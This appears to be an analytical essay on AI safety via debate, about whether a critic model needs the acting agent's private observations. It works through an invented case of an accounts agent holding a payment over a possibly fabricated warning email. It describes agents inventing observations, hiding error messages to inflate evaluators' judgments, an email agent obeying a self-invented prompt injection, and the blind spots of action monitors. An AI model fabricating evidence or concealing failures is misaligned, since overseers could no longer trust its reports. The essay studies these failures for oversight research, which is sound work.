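# Whether an opposing AI debater must share the acting agent's private observations

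## What does it mean for a critic not to have seen what the agent saw?

AI safety by debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more, or can do more, than the people in charge of them. Two AI systems argue, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which made the better case. The judge only has to tell good arguments from bad ones, with each debater pointing out the flaws in the other's arguments, and doesn't have to work out the answer alone.

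The method was first applied to questions and answers, but AI systems now also run commands, edit files, send email and move money. An acting agent is an AI system that takes or proposes an action and defends it. Its defence often relies on what it saw while working, such as web pages, messages and the output of commands. A critic is an AI system whose job is to find fault with the action, and it may have seen none of this. A private observation is anything the agent saw while working that the critic or the judge did not see. The question is how useful a critic is without the agent's private observations.

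### The debate game

In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two debaters receive the same question. Each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's, and they then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to reward whoever said the most useful true thing. Because the game is zero-sum, neither debater benefits from letting the other's falsehoods pass. The debate is meant for training, and afterwards the system can answer questions without an opponent.

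The scheme depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a debater trained to win should end up honest, because honesty is the winning strategy. "AI Safety via Debate" treats the claim as an empirical question for each setting, and supports it with an analogy to complexity theory and a small experiment on images.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two debaters, Alice and Bob, advising a traveller on where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska. Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. They go on until one of them sees no way to change the judge's mind and resigns. The judge follows a single line of objections to its end, without surveying everything there is to say about Alaska and Bali.

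Bob could answer Alice's passport objection because expedited service is public knowledge. Had Alice said that the passport office emailed her that morning to say it had suspended the service, Bob would have needed to see the email or find another way to answer her. Irving and colleagues ask for debaters of roughly equal strength, since a much stronger Alice might lie in ways Bob cannot refute, and they achieve this easily by having one model play both sides. This equalises the debaters' skill, but the two copies may still have read different things.

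The paper comes closest to this problem when it discusses questions too large to show a person, such as one about a ten-gigapixel photograph of the sky. Debaters may then reveal small pieces of the material to the judge, but the paper warns, "Debate only works if this revealed context cannot be a lie". It gives the example of a coin that never comes into view. Debating how the coin landed is useless because one debater can say heads and the other tails, and nothing they say afterwards can settle which is true.

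In that example the difficulty is the judge's, and both debaters might know how the coin landed. Suppose instead that only Alice looked. Bob now doesn't know whether to contest "heads". If he always contests it, he will often be attacking the truth, and if he never does, Alice can lie unchallenged. The central claim compares the effort of lying with the effort of refuting, and it seems to assume that the refuter can tell there is something to refute.

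Irving and colleagues spend only two sentences on agents that act in the world. A robot has to produce a sequence of actions and can compute each one only after taking the previous one, so training requires one debate per action. The paper doesn't say what the opponent sees at step forty, when the robot has forty steps of observations. This gap matters because agents were part of the motivation from the start. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language companion to the paper, mentions agents that work in computer security or coordinate large sets of industrial robots, where the observations are vast and mean little to humans. It proposes asking an AI to point out flaws in any proposed action.

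Companies have since built critics for agents, though mostly without debate. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer inside OpenAI's coding agent Codex that approves or denies actions while the agent works. This reviewer is a gate, meaning its objection blocks the action directly, whereas an opposing debater argues against the agent and leaves the decision to someone else. The reviewer is a separate model call because an agent under pressure to finish its task may treat an approval step as another obstacle. It does not examine every action. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can do only limited harm, and the other 720 went to review.

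Gates of this sort are now common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions of the company's coding agent on the Pro, Max and Team plans would run behind one from 14 August. A gate and an opposing debater do different jobs, but someone has to decide what each can see.

### A payment on hold

In an invented case, a company's accounts agent has access to the ledger, the payment system and a shared inbox. Someone in finance asks it to pay the supplier invoices due this week. The agent pays all but one, which it puts on hold, explaining that an email reported that the supplier's bank account had been taken over. The opposing debater, or critic, has not seen the inbox. It argues to the finance manager, who is the judge, that the payment should go out.

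The agent may be right, and the supplier may have sent exactly such a warning. But a prankster may have written the email, or it may have said only that the supplier was changing banks and the agent read too much into it, or there may have been no email at all. Money that reaches a thief is hard to recover, and a supplier who goes unpaid for no good reason has a fair grievance, so the critic can't avoid doing harm by always objecting or always keeping quiet.

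### Three gaps that are easy to confuse

People use "information asymmetry" for several situations that differ in who is missing what.

Sometimes only the judge hasn't seen what the agent saw. If both debaters have read the email but the finance manager, who is judging, has not, the critic can quote it or point out that it came from an unfamiliar address. Much of the experimental work on debate uses this arrangement. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) defines an information-asymmetric debate as one in which both debaters read the source text while the judge sees only the transcript. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes similar earlier experiments with hidden passages. In those experiments, debate could beat consultancy, where one AI argues to the judge with no opponent, because the debaters brought the judge evidence from the passage.

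Researchers want to know how well debate works when the debaters are much cleverer than the judge. Such debaters were hard to find in 2018, so as a substitute, Irving and colleagues hid text from the judge so that the debaters would know more. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Kenton and colleagues, argues that the gap between judge and debaters should ideally come from several abilities, including reasoning and creativity, and not from withheld information alone.

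In the held payment case, by contrast, the agent has read the email and the opposing critic hasn't. The finance manager may or may not have read it. Whether an opposing debater must share the agent's observations depends on how this difference between the debaters affects the debate, and findings about uninformed judges don't settle that. An experiment in which both debaters have the passage can't show how an opponent without it would have done.

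A critic may also have the email but be unable to interpret it. Perhaps the agent has handled thousands of messages from this supplier, so it notices that the phrasing is off. The critic reads the same text and headers and notices nothing. Giving it more documents may help very little.

The last two gaps both stem from a problem older than debate. In 2016 Paul Christiano, who later co-wrote the debate paper, was writing about "informed oversight", the problem of how an overseer can properly reward an agent that knows things about its own decision that the overseer doesn't. *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a compact version. Agent A produces an output $y$ and receives a reward $B(y)$ from an overseer B, who wants outputs that score well on B's own measure $U$. The arrangement works if $B(y)$ is a good enough estimate of $U(y)$ that A, with everything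 it knows, could not exploit the errors. B can fail at this even if it is smarter than A, because A may have had thoughts while producing $y$ that B never had.

In one of the entry's examples, A solves a whole Sudoku and hands over part of the grid. B can also solve the puzzle, but most of B's solutions don't match A's fragment, so B can't tell whether the fragment belongs to any full solution. In another, A produces a cat picture that may carry a hidden message. B wants clean pictures but can't tell them from tainted ones, so it must score them all alike. It then either rewards A for tainted pictures or fails to reward A for clean ones.

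In both examples, B has the complete output but not the history behind it. As a remedy, jessicat considers letting B see A's thought processes too, which helps only if B understands something about how A thinks. Irving and colleagues suggested a similar idea for debate, in which each debater would receive the other's activations, the internal numbers a neural network computes as it works. This would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute", but a debater who spots a lie must still get the judge to see it.

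In one respect, the accounts agent's critic has an easier problem than the Sudoku overseer, because it lacks a document that somebody could simply give it.

### Levels of access

A working agent leaves a record, the full log of the user's request, the agent's written reasoning, its tool calls and the tool outputs. (A tool output is whatever comes back when the agent reads a file, opens a page or runs a command.) The part of the record that a critic or judge receives is its view. *trajectory-judge* (2026) writes this down precisely. A run is

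$$\tau = (g, s_0, \dots, s_{T-1}, a), \qquad s_t = (h_t, c_t, o_t),$$

where $g$ is the request, $a$ the final reply, and each step $s_t$ consists of a thought $h_t$, a tool call $c_t$ and an observation $o_t$. The step view contains all of it. The outcome-only view is just $(g, a)$.

A critic can respond only to what it sees, so if two runs look the same to it, it has no basis for treating them differently, however capable it is. The study tested this on a simulated customer-support desk, comparing ordinary runs with faulty versions of them. In one type of fault, the agent issued a refund without checking that the customer was eligible, but its final reply was the same as in the ordinary run. With randomness switched off, a model that read only the request and the reply gave the same verdict, confidence and rationale for both runs in all 151 pairs.

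For the held payment, the levels of access run roughly as follows:

1. With the action alone, the critic sees that the agent put the invoice on hold, and perhaps the tool calls that came before.
2. With the request added, it also sees that finance asked for this week's invoices to go out.
3. With tool outputs added, it sees what came back from the inbox, including the email if there was one.
4. With the agent's written reasoning added, it sees why the agent believed the email, or whether it had doubts.
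5. With live access to the environment, it can open the inbox itself, look for other messages and check the supplier's details.

The critic first sees the email itself at the third level. Below that, the critic has at most the agent's account of what the email said.

Working systems exist at most of these levels. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that a gate that saw only tool calls blocked things users had plainly asked for. Anthropic settled on a gate that sees user messages and tool calls, but not the agent's own prose or any tool outputs. Google Chrome has a critic with a similarly narrow view. It checks whether a proposed action serves the user's goal, and it sees only metadata about that action, never unfiltered web content (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*).

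OpenAI has used levels of access further up the list. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the Codex reviewer typically gets user messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also run its own read-only checks, but rarely does. IT Brief UK reports that a monitor for the company's internal coding agents reads the full conversation history, including chains of thought. The level of access affected performance in OpenAI's *monitoring monitorability*, where monitors that saw only an agent's actions did worse than monitors that saw only its reasoning, and monitors with full access to the model's outputs did best.

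A critic can have one of these levels of access without having all the levels before it. The Codex reviewer has some live access but doesn't see the hidden reasoning, and Anthropic later gave its gate certain facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public. A critic with live access may also find something different from what the agent found, if someone has since deleted the email.

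Anthropic acknowledges that its chosen view limits what the gate can check. If the user never mentioned "job abc123" and the agent tries to cancel it, the gate can't tell whether the agent got that name from a query or made it up. A critic judging the held payment from the same view would have much the same problem. It would see the agent search the inbox and then put a hold on the invoice, but those two calls could look identical whether or not the warning was in the inbox.

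## What can a critic refute without the agent's observations?

### The indistinguishability argument

Suppose the accounts agent sometimes invents the warning email and words an invented report exactly as it would a true one. A critic that sees only the request, the hold and the report sees the same thing in both cases, so it objects to true and invented reports equally often.

Write $v$ for the critic's view. The rate at which it objects to invented reports is

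$$P(\text{objects}\mid\text{invented})=\sum_v P(\text{objects}\mid v)\,P(v\mid\text{invented}).$$

For true reports, the last term becomes $P(v\mid\text{true})$. If each view is equally likely in both cases, the two rates are equal, and we can call their common value $q$. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, then gives the odds for a finance manager who hears an objection:

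$$\frac{P(\text{invented}\mid\text{objects})}{P(\text{true}\mid\text{objects})}=\frac{q}{q}\cdot\frac{P(\text{invented})}{P(\text{true})}.$$

The $q$s cancel, so the critic's objection leaves the odds unchanged. A cleverer critic has a different $P(\text{objects}\mid v)$, but the new value appears in both rates, so it also cancels. Eloquence doesn't help either, since the same calculation applies to any speech the critic might give.

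Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) give a more general condition in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* Let $Y$ be the right answer, $M$ the debate transcript and $X_0$ the information the judge had before the debate. The transcript can help an ideal judge only if $I(Y;M\mid X_0)>0$, meaning $M$ carries information about $Y$ beyond what $X_0$ contains. The critic in the payment case adds no such information.

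A critic without the agent's observations may mislead a real judge, because a confident objection can be persuasive even without evidence. Chen and colleagues had pairs of models debate whether an AI-written answer contained an error. For four of the six pairs, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the better model working alone, on a measure that gives extra weight to catching errors. The transcripts contained much fabricated evidence and overconfidence.

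The argument assumes that the agent can assert things without proof, that the manager can't look in the inbox, and that the critic knows nothing that correlates with whether a report is true or invented. It also assumes that the manager has seen no more than the critic. Otherwise the critic might say something useful by accident. For example, it might mention that the supplier's bookkeeper retired in March, and a manager who had glimpsed the email might remember her signature on it.

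Irving and colleagues designed a game for human players in which two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge doesn't. Each debater may reveal one pixel to the judge. If Alice claims that a certain pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal it and win. If he leaves it hidden, he has in effect conceded that she is right. In informal play, the researchers found lying extremely hard. If Bob had not seen the photograph, his silence would concede nothing. He could still use his pixel to test one of Alice's claims, but he would have to guess which one.

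Theoretical work on debate has tended to assume that the opposing debater sees the agent's observations. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model debate as a game in which chance picks a world $w$ and both debaters see all of it. The debaters answer a question about $w$ and take turns arguing, and then the judge runs one experiment, such as checking a single fact. In a simplified version of the game, the world is a list of features and each argument reveals the value of one. If each debater has at least as many turns as there are relevant features, the debate leads to the truth.

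Debaters in this simplified version can't lie about a feature. Kovařík and Carey justify the restriction by saying that a debater wouldn't benefit from lying if the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could then test and punish it. In the held-payment case, the critic can't point out the lie and the manager can't test for it. Kovařík and Carey also suggest an extension in which the debaters get imperfect observations $I_1(w)$ and $I_2(w)$ in place of $w$, and they note that this matters for questions about people's preferences, such as where to eat. But they prove nothing about that version, so their positive results don't cover a critic who hasn't seen the inbox.

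### A thousand held payments

Suppose the agent has put 1,000 payments on hold, each time citing a warning email, and 50 of those emails never existed. If a critic that can't see the inbox objects to one hold in ten, about five of its 100 objections will concern invented emails. If it objects to every hold, it will be right 50 times out of 1,000. However often it objects, it will be right about 5% of the time, the same as if the manager picked holds at random.

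Suppose the critic can now read the inbox and objects to 90% of the invented emails, missing a few because the agent's descriptions are vague enough to match a real message. It also wrongly objects to 2% of the true reports, perhaps because someone has since moved or deleted the email. That makes 45 correct objections and 19 mistaken ones.

A critic that can see only who wrote to the inbox and when can catch some invented emails but not others. It will notice if the supplier sent nothing that week, but if the supplier sent an ordinary invoice the same morning, it can't tell that invoice from the invented email. Suppose it objects to half the invented emails and 5% of the real ones.

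| What the critic sees | Objections to invented emails (of 50) | Objections to real emails (of 950) | Share of objections that are right | Share of invented emails among holds it lets pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the inbox (objects to one in ten) | 5 | 95 | 5% | 5% |
| Sender and time only | 25 | 47.5 | 34% | 2.7% |
| The whole inbox | 45 | 19 | 70% | 0.5% |

The last column matters because a critic's silence can also be informative. When a critic with the whole inbox doesn't challenge a hold, the chance that the email was invented drops from one in 20 to about one in 190, but it stays at one in 20 when the silent critic doesn't have the inbox.

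Although 70% of the critic's objections are correct, the manager shouldn't release all 64 disputed payments, because 19 would go to accounts that thieves control. But the objections are a good guide to which suppliers to phone. Sixty-four calls guided by this critic would uncover 45 invented emails, compared with about three if the calls were guided by the critic without the inbox.

Real emails outnumber invented ones by 19 to 1 here, so the false alarm rate (how often the critic objects to real emails) strongly affects what share of its objections are right. If the critic with the inbox objected to 5% of real emails instead of 2%, fewer than half its objections would be right.

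The share of objections that are right can also mislead. If the agent invented half its emails, a critic without the inbox would be right half the time, even though it cannot tell invented emails from real ones. It is safer to compare the critic's objection rates on invented and real emails, as *trajectory-judge* does with faulty and clean runs at its simulated support desk.

A critic that cannot see the inbox might still have some evidence about whether an email is real, because invented emails may differ from real ones in content. madewithlove's *My email agent invented a prompt injection then fell for it* describes an email agent that made up a message and acted on it. The message was a prompt injection, which is a set of instructions planted in content an AI reads to take over its behaviour. The developer notes that an agent guessing at a typical email should have produced a newsletter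 or a receipt, and suspects that the model drew on training data in which attacks on email agents are a standard example.

If agents generally invent dramatic emails, a critic could do better than 5% by objecting to dramatic ones, but I wouldn't rely much on a single anecdote. A critic that distrusts unusual emails will also object to many of the holds that keep money from thieves, because genuine warnings about stolen bank accounts are rare and dramatic too.

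### What the critic can still refute

The agent's report usually contains more than the claim that an email exists, and the critic may be able to refute some of it. Suppose the agent reports that the warning arrived on Thursday, but the payment system shows that the hold was placed on Wednesday. The critic can point out the contradiction without seeing the inbox.

Kovařík and Carey think that debates about complicated matters will often depend on claims like this. They imagine two debaters disagreeing over whether a picture shows a dog or a cat. One calls a brown patch the dog's ear, and the other calls it a collar on a white cat. The exchange continues until one of them contradicts their own answer or an earlier commitment, or makes a claim specific enough for the judge to check. A debater can point out a contradiction without having seen the picture.

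The critic can also try to draw out a contradiction by asking questions. If the agent cites an email, for example, the critic can ask which address it came from and whether it mentioned the invoice number. An agent that has the email can read off the answers, while an agent that made it up has to invent more details and keep them consistent with everything the critic can look up. How well this works depends on the agent. A capable liar could keep its story short and check each answer against the record, and an honest agent might misremember the date at the end of a long run.

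The critic can also refute impossible claims, but it needs some outside knowledge to do so. Suppose the agent claims that the email named the bank account the company usually pays into, but the company has always paid this supplier by cheque. Something in the report is wrong. The critic may not know whether the agent invented the email or misread it, but either way the manager has good reason to doubt the hold.

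The critic can also object that the agent skipped a check. Suppose company policy requires a phone call to the supplier, on a number already on file, before anyone holds a payment over suspected fraud. If the critic can see the agent's tool calls and they include no phone call, its objection is correct even if the email was real. The critic hasn't shown that the agent lied, but it may have given the manager enough reason to send the case back.

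Finally, some actions are wrong whatever the agent saw. For example, the agent could have sent the payment to a new bank account named in the email instead of holding it. If there was no email, the agent would have had no reason to use that account. If a thief wrote the email, the thief would have the money. If the supplier wrote it, the agent should still have phoned before paying into an account nobody had confirmed. The critic can argue that the payment was wrong without knowing whether the email existed or who wrote it.

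To put this more exactly, let $O(v)$ be the set of observations the agent might have made, given the critic's view $v$, and let $U(a,o)$ be how good action $a$ is if the agent observed $o$. The critic can refute $a$ without the observation if it can name an alternative $a'$ such that

$$U(a',o)>U(a,o)\quad\text{for every } o\in O(v).$$

This condition is hard to meet. A phone call takes a few minutes, so paying at once would have been slightly better if the email was genuine and the new account correct. The critic will usually argue instead that its alternative is far better in the bad cases and only slightly worse in the good ones. That argument depends on how likely the bad cases are, but a rough estimate is often enough.

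The critic can't attack the original hold this way. Holding is better than paying if the warning was real, and worse if the agent invented it. The critic can argue that the agent should have told finance sooner or phoned the supplier, but whether the agent should have paid depends entirely on the email.

### Making the agent prove what it saw

A natural reply is that the judge should disregard any observation the agent can't prove. An agent would then gain nothing by inventing an email. The critic wouldn't need to detect inventions, because it could point out that the agent had offered no proof.

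Lawyers call this kind of rule a burden of proof. Hay's *Allocating the Burden of Proof* defines it as a default that a court follows when neither side presents the evidence. The side with the burden then loses. One drawback is that a party may lose despite being in the right, because the evidence never reached the court.

In the payment example, if the agent can't prove any of its observations, the manager releases all 1,000 payments. This corrects the 50 holds based on invented warnings but sends the other 950 payments to accounts that thieves control. If the agent can produce the email for 80% of the real warnings, the manager keeps 760 sound holds but still overturns the other 190, along with the 50 unfounded ones.

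The judge could instead believe the agent unless the critic disproves its report. But a critic without the inbox can't disprove anything that depends on the email, so the judge would accept all 50 inventions, and the agent would have no reason not to invent more. Hay makes a good case for the equivalent rule in court, which puts the burden of proof on the defendant, but in Hay's model both parties have the evidence and only the court lacks it. Plaintiffs therefore don't bring claims they know are bad, because they know defendants can disprove them. The remaining claims are sound, and nobody has to spend money proving them.

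I don't think either rule is right for every action. Hay finds that placing the burden of proof on a party is harder to justify when that party is likely to be right, when its evidence is expensive to present, when it has a lot at stake, and when a wrong decision against it seriously harms society. The accounts agent is right about 95% of its holds, and wrongly overruling it sends money to a thief, so a strict burden looks like a mistake. If the agent wanted to change a supplier's bank details because of an email, a wrongful refusal would cause only a short delay, so the manager could reasonably insist on proof.

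The judge can also treat missing proof as evidence and decide how much weight it deserves. Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, studies an arbitrator who must rely on what two interested parties submit and is unsure how good their information is. The arbitrator should adjust the decision rule to how well informed the parties are likely to be.

In the payment case, suppose honest agents attach the email whenever they can and nobody can forge one. If they can attach it 80% of the time, then 240 of 1,000 holds arrive without it and 50 of those are inventions, so a missing email raises the chance that a hold is an invention from 5% to 21%. If they can attach it 99% of the time, the chance rises to 84%, and the manager should usually overrule the agent. The manager therefore needs to know how often honest agents can attach the email.

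An action is harder to justify when it depends on several facts. Kovařík and Carey describe "unfair questions", where one side must establish every part of a claim and the other only has to avoid helping. To justify the hold, the agent may have to show that the email arrived, that the supplier sent it, that it reported a theft, and that it concerned the account on the invoice. Suppose, as in their example, that the facts are independent and each initially has a 50% chance of being true. If all four are true but the agent has time to prove only two, the judge should put the chance that the hold is justified at one in four. A critic that knows nothing about the email can then win because the agent ran out of time to prove the rest.

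### What agents learn from evaluators who see only part

Rules of evidence also affect how an agent behaves, at least if its training rewards it for convincing the judge. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare examples of a model's behaviour and the model learns to produce what they prefer. In the paper's setup, the agent sees everything that happens, while the human evaluator sees only part of it, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to prefer the run that seems better given that belief.

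A run has a true value $G$ and an apparent value $G_{\text{obs}}$. Their averages over the runs produced by a policy $\pi$ (the agent's way of choosing actions) are $J(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$. Standard training pushes the agent towards a high $J_{\text{obs}}$. The evaluator can overestimate a run, by $E^+=\max(0,\,G_{\text{obs}}-G)$, or underestimate it, by $E^-=\max(0,\,G-G_{\text{obs}})$. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy. In deceptive inflation, the policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and leads the evaluator to overestimate more. In overjustification, the policy leads the evaluator to underestimate less but has a lower $J$.

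Their main theorem compares a policy $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ that looks best but isn't with a policy $\pi^*$ that is best but doesn't look it. If what the evaluator sees is a fixed function of what happened, then $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is fairly simple. Since $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ looks better and does worse, the gap between appearance and reality must be larger for it:

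$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{obs}})-J(\pi_{\text{obs}})>J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)-J(\pi^*).$$

Each side of this inequality is the policy's average overestimation minus its average underestimation. For the left side to be larger, $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must cause more overestimation or less underestimation.

The paper illustrates both outcomes with an agent that installs software while a person reads the log. In one example, the agent can hide any error message by adding a few characters to a command. If the second package doesn't appear in the log, the person can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failed installation. When the person thinks hiding is unlikely, the agent learns to hide errors. In the other example, a successful installation normally leaves nothing in the log. When the person is too suspicious of seeing nothing there, the agent learns to print a long log that the person would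 rather not read. An agent under a strict burden of proof would have a similar reason to spend its time documenting emails when it should be paying invoices.

Lang and colleagues didn't include a critic, but their theorem covers an evaluator with any beliefs about what produced a given log. A critic that reads only the same log can change those beliefs, for example by making the evaluator more suspicious. More suspicion might stop the agent from hiding errors, or it might lead the agent to pad its logs. The critic can't tell from the log how much suspicion is warranted.

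Accounting for the evaluator's limited view during training helps somewhat. In four small test cases where standard training failed to find the best policy, training with a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs found it in three, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck. But some outcomes still look the same to the evaluator. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so the evaluator's choices can be used to infer only an average value for the two cases. A training process could fit those choices perfectly and still assign a very high value to suppressing errors.

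These results assume an evaluator who weighs every possible sequence of events behind a log, which real people don't do. Lang and colleagues expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice. They also describe an unrealistic case in which the problem disappears because the evaluator reasons perfectly and knows the agent's exact policy. Such an evaluator could give correct feedback on average without observing anything. For example, a manager who knew that the agent invents 5% of its warnings could mark it down by the right amount, but still wouldn't know which 50 of 1,000 held payments to release.

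## What do formal models say about opponents with unequal information?

The held payment is one invented case, but researchers have also studied disputes before a less informed judge in general terms. Computer scientists ask what a debater could prove, while economists ask what an interested party would choose to show.

### Proofs about debate

Computer scientists group yes-or-no problems by the resources a machine needs to solve them. P contains the problems a machine can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. NP contains the problems for which a machine can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time. PSPACE contains the problems a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, including perfect play in board games with a turn limit.

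Irving and colleagues proved that debate brings all of PSPACE within reach of a polynomial-time judge. For each problem in the class there is such a judge $H$, and a polynomial number of turns, for which perfect play gives the right answer. If $q$ is the question and $x_0, x_1, \dots$ are the debaters' statements, Alice can win when

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\dots)=1.$$

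The debater who speaks first needs an opening statement that leaves her with a good answer to every reply Bob could make. Each later answer must do the same until the last turn, when the judge reads the exchange and says yes.

One example is a debate over how many primes there are below 100. Suppose Alice says 26, when there are 25. She must also say how many are below 50. If she gives the true figure of 15, she is committed to 11 between 50 and 99, where there are only 10. Bob points to that half, and Alice splits it again. After about seven rounds, she is defending the claim that one number, say 91, is prime. The judge needs only some addition and a single test, which shows that 91 is 7 times 13, so Bob wins.

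Bob can pick the right half each time because he can count primes himself. In the theorem, both debaters have unlimited computing power, and the question contains all the information they need.

Suppose the accounts agent says that 26 of the 100 messages in its inbox warn of stolen bank accounts, when only 25 do. A critic with the inbox can follow the same steps and lead the finance manager to the one message the agent has misdescribed. A critic without the inbox has to guess which half to pick at each step, and its chance of reaching that message is about one in 100. The manager would do as well by opening a message at random. Unlimited computing power doesn't help this critic, because it can't calculate what is in the inbox.

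Later protocols need less computing power but still assume that both debaters have the same information. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates in which an honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited time. In one version, Alice writes out her whole computation, Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks that step.

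The computation can query an oracle for answers it can't compute itself. The oracle represents human judgement and outside information such as search results, sensor readings and replies from other software. The model can therefore include an agent's tool outputs, but both debaters and the judge can query the same oracle, so if it represents the agent's inbox, all three have access to that inbox.

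Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that debaters could have such access in practice because a trained model can predict what a human rater would say. That is plausible for one of their examples, whether a study of caffeine and learning has a clear methodological flaw, since a model may learn what raters think of flawed studies. It's much less plausible for an observation such as whether a particular supplier wrote on Thursday, which a model can't learn from raters.

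The same difficulty affects the version for oracles whose answers vary. In that version, Alice states how likely a given answer is, and if Bob disputes her figure, the judge checks it against fresh samples. The judge can do this for the caffeine study by asking more raters, but cannot do it for an email that someone has since deleted. The paper leaves open what happens when the debaters have only an approximately correct oracle, which is the case it mentions that is most similar to a critic with a poorer view than the agent's.

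*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) also limits how much the judge has to read. If a circuit of $s$ simple logical operations computes the answer, the judge needs at most $\log_2 s+3$ bits, or about 23 bits for a million operations. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads only Bob's pointer and three of Alice's values. This is enough because Bob is ready to check all million values and the input, which both debaters see.

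*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents another protocol, which seems at first to require less of Bob. It is designed for arguments that contain a flaw nobody can locate. For example, Alice might claim that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two primes, and support this by claiming that each of several ranges contains no factor. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but there is no known fast way to find its factors. Both debaters therefore know that at least one of her claims about the ranges is false, but neither can say which.

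In the new protocol, Bob gives each claim a probability instead of having to choose among them, and Alice has to say which probability is wrong and in which direction. If one of $q$ claims is false and she has no better idea than Bob which one, he can give each a $1/q$ chance of being false, and she has little to gain by challenging him. An honest Bob can match Alice on average with effort comparable to hers. An honest Alice can win if she can answer her own subclaims and if small changes in their probabilities wouldn't overturn her conclusion.

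A critic that hasn't read the inbox can't rely on Bob's strategy, even though Bob no longer has to know where the lie is. Bob is safe only because Alice can't tell his probabilities from the truth, and an agent that has read the inbox can tell whether "95% likely" is too high or too low for a particular email. The proof also constructs Bob by letting him query Alice's strategy as he works, and the protocol gives every party the same input and the same oracle.

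*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols with no opponent, in which a single prover convinces the verifier about a computation that queries an oracle. These protocols avoid the problem of informing a critic, but they leave all the checking to the verifier.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, outlines how a developer might argue that an AI agent doing research inside the company is safe to use. One of the main steps in the argument is inferring honesty from good performance in debate. If the agent's claims depend on experiments whose results only it has seen, a proof that assumes both debaters have the same information doesn't by itself support that step.

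### Debates with hidden messages

Some theorists study debaters who see different information, and their results could suggest that keeping a debater ignorant is useful. John Reif began this work in 1979 with games in which one player can't see all of the other's moves. Demirci and Say (2012), in *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness*, treat such games as debates. A prover argues that the answer is yes, a refuter argues that it is no, and a verifier reads what both write. The refuter can send the verifier some messages that the prover doesn't see.

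The table shows which problems each kind of verifier can decide. A verifier with constant memory has the same small amount of memory however long the question is.

| What the prover sees of the refuter's messages | Constant memory | Constant memory and a fixed number of coin tosses | Polynomial time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | Regular languages | P | PSPACE |
| None of them | NSPACE($n$) | PSPACE | PSPACE |
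| Some of them | E | EXPTIME | PSPACE |

Regular languages are the problems that a constant-memory machine can solve alone, such as whether a string contains an even number of ones. An open debate therefore adds nothing for such a verifier if it tosses no coins. Hiding all the refuter's messages takes it to NSPACE($n$), the problems that a machine can solve with memory proportional to the question's length if it may guess. Hiding only some of them takes it to E, the problems solvable in $2^{O(n)}$ steps. (EXPTIME allows even longer, with a polynomial in the exponent.)

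*Probabilistic verifiers for asymmetric debates* (Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz, 2018) gives a protocol that shows why it helps to hide the refuter's moves from the prover. The prover writes out a long computation as a series of snapshots of a machine. The refuter marks a place in one snapshot and the same place in the next, to show that the change between them breaks the machine's rules. The verifier remembers only the few symbols next to each mark, and tosses coins to check that the two places match, because the refuter may also cheat. If the prover could see the first mark, it could write the correct symbols at that place in the next snapshot and cheat somewhere else.

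Here the prover, the side under examination, corresponds to the acting agent. The refuter corresponds to the critic and sees everything the prover writes. The verifier sees everything from both. Demirci and colleagues compare this to a debate in which one debater is deaf and learns only what the opponent chooses to write on a board. To apply this idea to the held payment, an operator would hide the critic's questions from the agent, for example by letting the critic ask the manager to check the sender's address before the agent had finished its account. The protocol gives no reason to hide the inbox from the critic.

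The benefit also depends on the verifier having very little memory. Hiding messages makes no difference in the last column of the table, which describes the kind of judge in the 2018 theorem.

*Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (Gezer, 2026) comes closer to the problem of private observations. It studies a debate about a machine that reads its input through several heads at once. The prover reports what every head reads, but the verifier can follow only one head, which it picks in secret, so it may miss a false report about another. A refuter who notices a false report concedes the round. If the verifier was following that head, it rejects the prover's claim. Otherwise, a new round starts and the verifier picks again. With ten heads, the verifier has at least a one in 20 chance of catching a lie in each round, so a prover who lies every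 time has less than a 1% chance of escaping detection for 90 rounds.

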